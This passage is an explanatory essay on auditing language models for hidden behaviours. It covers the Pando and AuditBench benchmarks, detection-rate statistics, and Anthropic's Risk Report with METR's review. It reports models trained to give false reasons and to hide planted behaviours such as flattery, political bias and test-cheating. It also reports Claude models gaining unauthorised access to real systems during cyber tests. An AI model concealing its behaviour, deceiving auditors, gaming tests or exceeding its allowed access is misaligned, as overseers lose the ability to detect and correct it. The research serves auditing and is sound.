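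Whether an answer key is independent therefore depends on the method being tested. Nanda and colleagues' ablations support their five frequencies beyond the Fourier analysis, because removing the wrong frequencies would have done little damage to the network's performance. The frequencies are a reasonable answer key for a method that reads weights, but a weaker one for a method that itself uses ablation. Researchers still dispute whether the network combines the frequencies by the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, so a benchmark should not penalize a method for choosing either.

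Predictions about errors are useful independent evidence of which algorithm a network uses. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, go further by calculating part of the solution before training begins. When the task is to combine reorderings of five objects, each input is one of 120 reorderings, which the network could represent in up to 120 dimensions. Using only the task's multiplication table, they derived two sets of 16 dimensions, either of which is enough to solve the task. Networks confined to one of these sets from the start generalised after a median of 150 training steps instead of 64,050. Networks trained without intervention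 ended with a median of 90.5 percent of their input representation in one of the two sets, compared with about 13 percent at the start.

That prediction was made without examining a trained network, so it can fairly test a method that claims to find the dimensions a network uses. It does not determine what the network computes with those dimensions, which is where the two earlier accounts of this task differed. For modular addition with a prime modulus such as 113, the theory also cannot predict that a network will use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, because every frequency is sufficient in principle.

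The extracted programs need similar support, because Huang and colleagues selected them for matching the network's outputs on the kind of input it was trained for. The copying program can be tested on other kinds of input. In the string "c a b a d", both "b" and "d" follow an "a", so the program would give them equal scores after copying the first "a". If the original transformer also gives "b" and "d" similar scores at that point, this would support the program with evidence that Huang and colleagues did not use to select it.

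## Decision rules planted in language models, and what they imply for auditing

Someone who audits a language model wants to know whether it treats some users differently or behaves worse when oversight is low, and may not be able to trust the model's own account. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a test for this situation in *Pando*. They fine-tuned (further trained) a small language model into 720 versions that each follow a different hidden rule, then tested whether interpretability tools help an outsider predict each version's decisions.

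### A hidden rule over ten fields

Each model answers yes or no to one kind of case: buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Every case has ten fields. For a car, five fields have two possible values (such as black or white) and five are numbers (such as price). The hidden rule is a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in an answer. A tree of depth d uses d of the ten fields and has 2<sup>d</sup> end points, called leaves.

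For each model, the researchers sampled a new tree with a depth of 1 to 4. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of that tree's decisions, and kept only models that were right more than 95 percent of the time.

They also controlled how the models explain their decisions. They trained a third of the models to give only decisions, another third to add the true reason, and the rest to add a false reason taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the first. This guards against what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If an auditor could have learned the rule by asking the model, a tool that seems to reveal it may have contributed nothing.

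They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Consider the best possible predictor, which already has the new case, the decisions observed so far and the model's stated reasons. Giving it a tool's output as well can raise its accuracy by at most

√(I / 2),

where I is the amount of information about the new decision that the output adds to all of this, measured in natural-log units. If I is 0, the tool cannot help. If I is 0.02, it can add at most 10 percentage points.

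### A tree of depth two

Suppose the rule for cars is to buy one with all-wheel drive if it costs less than $50,000 and one with front-wheel drive if it costs $50,000 or more. An auditor sees four decisions.

| Drivetrain | Price | Colour | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-wheel | $30,000 | black | yes |
| all-wheel | $80,000 | white | no |
| front-wheel | $30,000 | white | no |
| front-wheel | $80,000 | black | yes |

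"Buy black cars" fits all four and is simpler than the true rule, but it wrongly rejects a white car with all-wheel drive at $30,000, which the model would buy. A model trained to give false reasons might even cite colour as the reason for its first decision. A tool that measures how strongly each field affects the decision could correct the mistake by giving colour a low score.

In the benchmark, the auditor is a pair of OpenAI language models. GPT-5.1 reads ten decisions and the output of at most one tool, then writes down a rule. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 further cases.

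A tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, so ten decisions cannot cover them all. If each case is equally likely to reach any leaf, ten cases reach only 7.6 leaves on average. Even an auditor who knew every question in the tree, but had to learn the answer at each leaf from the examples, would be right only about 74 percent of the time. The query budget therefore partly explains the low scores at depth 4.

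### What the tools added

The table shows the average percentage of new decisions that each agent predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten decisions | Models that give no reasons | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
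| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, with a search over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The researchers got the model to give its reasons by starting its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue. The gradient tool adds up the sizes of the gradients over the words in each field, and relevance patching does much the same with a modified backward pass. The logit lens shows which words an intermediate layer would predict if it were the last one, and circuit tracing maps how features influence each other and the output.

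When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked better than any tool. In the other two groups, relevance patching did best, beating the ten decisions alone by 3.7 to 4.7 points. It helped more with finding the right fields. On a score that penalises both missed fields and wrongly named ones, it reached 78.4 out of 100 for models without reasons, compared with 61.6 for the decisions alone. At depth 4, it led by 22.7 points on this score but by only 3.6 in accuracy, because an agent that knows the fields still has to work out the thresholds and answers.

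To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that several methods gave to individual fields of the car models. After accounting for which field it was and what value it had, whether a field belonged to the rule explained a further 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching scores. For the logit lens, it explained only 2 percent, while the field's identity explained 47 percent. The logit lens therefore mostly reflected what the prompt was about, and very little of how the model used it. Autoencoder scores separated the rule's fields from the others no better than chance, so GPT-5.1 cannot have failed merely by misreading them. However, the autoencoders were ready-made for Gemma before fine-tuning taught it the rules, so they may lack features for what the fine-tuning added.

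The last row of the table makes the gains harder to interpret. It gives the results of a simple program that generates decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten decisions and predicts by a vote among them. The program has no access to the network's internals, yet it beat GPT-5.1 without tools in all three groups and came within 0.2 points of relevance patching on the models that give false reasons. It has an unfair advantage because it considers only trees, and the rule is a tree. But its success shows that GPT-5.1 left some of the information in the ten decisions unused. The limit on what a tool can add holds only for a perfect predictor, so relevance patching may partly have helped by drawing GPT-5.1's attention to evidence it already had.

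### Searching for a hidden behaviour

In *Pando*, the agent knows the ten fields and the two possible answers. The search is much more open in other exercises, often called auditing games, where auditors try to find an unknown behaviour that someone has planted in a model.

*AuditBench* describes two exercises from 2025 with human auditors. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective that led a model to exploit flaws in its reward. In the other, auditors with only outside access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Exercises with human auditors are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards, so more recent ones use language models instead.

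*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes a simple game in which a model learns to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The auditor, another language model, sees one prompt and one response and guesses the word. In some conditions it also sees words extracted from the model's activations. These can reveal the secret because the word is active inside the model even though nobody has mentioned it. But Zhong and colleagues note that strong black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, can do better on secrets of this kind.

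Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

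| What the agent could do besides chatting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write many messages in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Start many of the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Read results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best techniques use no information from inside the network. In each, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the techniques did no better than chatting.

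Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the average success rate was 40.2 percent with chat alone and 46.9 percent across five such tools. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. Having the model continue plain text revealed the planted behaviour in 86.6 percent of investigations of the easiest models. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write more of them, so the result depends as much on how the researchers planted the behaviour as on the technique. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

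Sometimes a tool revealed useful evidence but the agent did not use it. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The autoencoder did help with a model sceptical of AI regulation, raising the number of successful investigations from 1 to 8 out of 16, but having a helper model start the answers raised it to 15.

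### Predicting behaviour without knowing the algorithm

None of these exercises requires an auditor to work out how the network computes its behaviour. In *AuditBench*, "It flatters the user" is a complete answer. *Pando* requires a more detailed answer, since its answer key lists the fields and thresholds, but Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the fine-tuned models store their rules as trees.

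Under the invented rule for cars, the model buys a car that either has all-wheel drive or costs at least $50,000, but not both. This is XOR, which the small Boolean networks could compute by two different formulas. A language model might use either formula, and an auditor who predicted every purchase correctly would still not know which.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a model's mechanism matters because two models can behave identically on a test while one of them relies on a brittle shortcut. An auditor who only needs to predict familiar cases may not care about this difference. In the paper's example, a translation model learns from data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that affects the choice of a masculine word might then represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first reading would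 be evidence that the model infers gender from a profession, but both fit the training data equally well. Sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs could distinguish them. Lee, Liu and colleagues therefore want interpretability claims to be predictive, falsifiable and reproducible.

### What a detection rate is worth

All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a planted behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the benchmark's success rates don't measure false alarms. In a real audit, false alarms can matter more than missed cases. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 models have a hidden mechanism, and a method detects 90 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the others. It would flag 90 models correctly and 990 wrongly.

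| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mechanism | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No hidden mechanism | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are correct, or about 8 percent. With detection rate d, false alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of correct alarms is

db / (db + f(1 − b)).

Reducing the false alarm rate to 1 percent would raise that share to 48 percent. Even at 8 percent, an alarm is useful because it raises the probability of a hidden mechanism eightfold. That justifies further investigation but doesn't establish that a mechanism exists.

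A pass looks more reassuring, because only 10 of the 8,920 models that pass have a hidden mechanism (0.11 percent). But this figure depends heavily on the detection rate. If the method finds 90 percent of planted mechanisms but only 20 percent of real ones, 80 of the 8,990 models that pass have one (0.89 percent), which is barely below the initial estimate of 1 percent. Such a drop in detection is possible, since changing only how the behaviour was planted and concealed in *AuditBench* lowered the average success rate from 51.3 to 22.2 percent.

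The detection rate is itself an estimate. Suppose a method finds the planted mechanism in all of 20 test models. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses is (1 − m)<sup>20</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

m = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.139,

so at 95 percent confidence the method may still miss almost 14 percent of such models. To bring that limit below 1 percent, it would have to succeed on 299 models without a miss.

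These numbers assume that every test model is an independent trial. A method with a perfect record on the 56 models of *AuditBench* would have an upper limit of 5.2 percent on its failure rate. But if the method always succeeds or always fails on all four versions of a behaviour, there are only 14 independent trials, and the limit rises to 19.3 percent. *Pando* has a new tree for each of its 720 models, but they all come from one base model and one training recipe.

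Failing an easy test can be much stronger evidence about a method than passing one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method that works in real audits passes an easy test 95 percent of the time, and one that doesn't work passes 60 percent of the time. Someone who starts with even odds that a method works should be 61 percent confident in it if it passes and 11 percent confident if it fails. A failure is weaker evidence if planting the rule may have caused it, for example through unusually small gradients like those in InterpBench.

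### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, compared planted behaviours with unplanted ones. They collected language models' unexpected answers to prompts that came mostly from real users, and had another model search for the cause by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

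In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools that read activations, which were sparse autoencoders and two kinds of model trained to describe activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models it studied. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and after an overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools.

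Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with auditing games, where they say the same kinds of tools clearly helped. That is too generous to sparse autoencoders, which helped little overall in *AuditBench*, but their explanation of the contrast is plausible. Narrow fine-tuning activates a concept unrelated to the conversation, like the secret word, so an auditor can look for whatever does not belong. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually already in the prompt. Descriptions of the activations mentioned both the cause and the behaviour in nearly every case, but one of the tools explicitly connected them in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit mattered.

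The experiment excluded interventions, because changing the prompt or the activations would have come close to running the test itself. It also did not include the gradient-based tools that did best in *Pando*. The negative result therefore applies only to a particular type of tool, and nobody has yet shown whether relevance patching would do better on natural behaviours.

Planted rules may also be easier to find because networks learn them unusually strongly, as with the triggers planted in image classifiers. Size is also a difficulty, since even for a two-billion-parameter model and ten short prompts, Zhong and colleagues had to filter the output of circuit tracing and cut it to about 200,000 tokens before GPT-5.1 could read it.

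A real model also has many mechanisms at work at once, and finding one does not show that the others are harmless. *AuditBench* had a mild form of this problem, because Llama already had quirks before anyone planted a behaviour, so an agent could report a real problem and still receive no credit. Features found in one setting also may not carry over to another. Lee and colleagues cite an autoencoder feature for refusing requests that was found in chat data and failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

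Mechanisms that nobody thought to plant are the hardest to prepare for. An auditing tool can miss what its designers overlooked. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. When the agent in *AuditBench* could read Petri's results, it found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 investigations, compared with 60 when it only chatted with the models. The agent had relied on Petri's results and explored less by itself. Some planted mechanisms can also be provably hard to detect.

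### An audit without an answer key

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk of the company's models causing catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour is low. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to undermine oversight without detection. Much of the later argument depends on this claim, because a lack of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misbehaviour. The company also draws on experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned. Its listed limitations include that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

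METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They found the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

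The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues write that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Unlike a guess in *AuditBench*, neither assessment can be marked right or wrong. The calculation for the 10,000 models needs a detection rate and a base rate, and both are unknown for serious misalignment in Anthropic's models. The reviewers' doubt is essentially about the detection rate. Their argument from limited capabilities needs neither rate, because a model that could not cause a catastrophe is safe in this respect whatever mechanisms it contains. That argument will weaken as models become more capable.

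Incidents discovered by other means can provide a small set of known answers for checking an audit. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems because a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for such incidents. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. While assembling material for METR, staff discovered that the scan had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and this set contained a fourth incident. The mistake was in choosing which transcripts to search, a step that a benchmark with a fixed list of test models does not cover.

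Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. By the same calculation as for the 20 test models, a search that finds four out of four could have a miss rate of up to 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That limit assumes that the known incidents are typical of any that remain, which they may not be, because all four came from tests built by the same outside partner.
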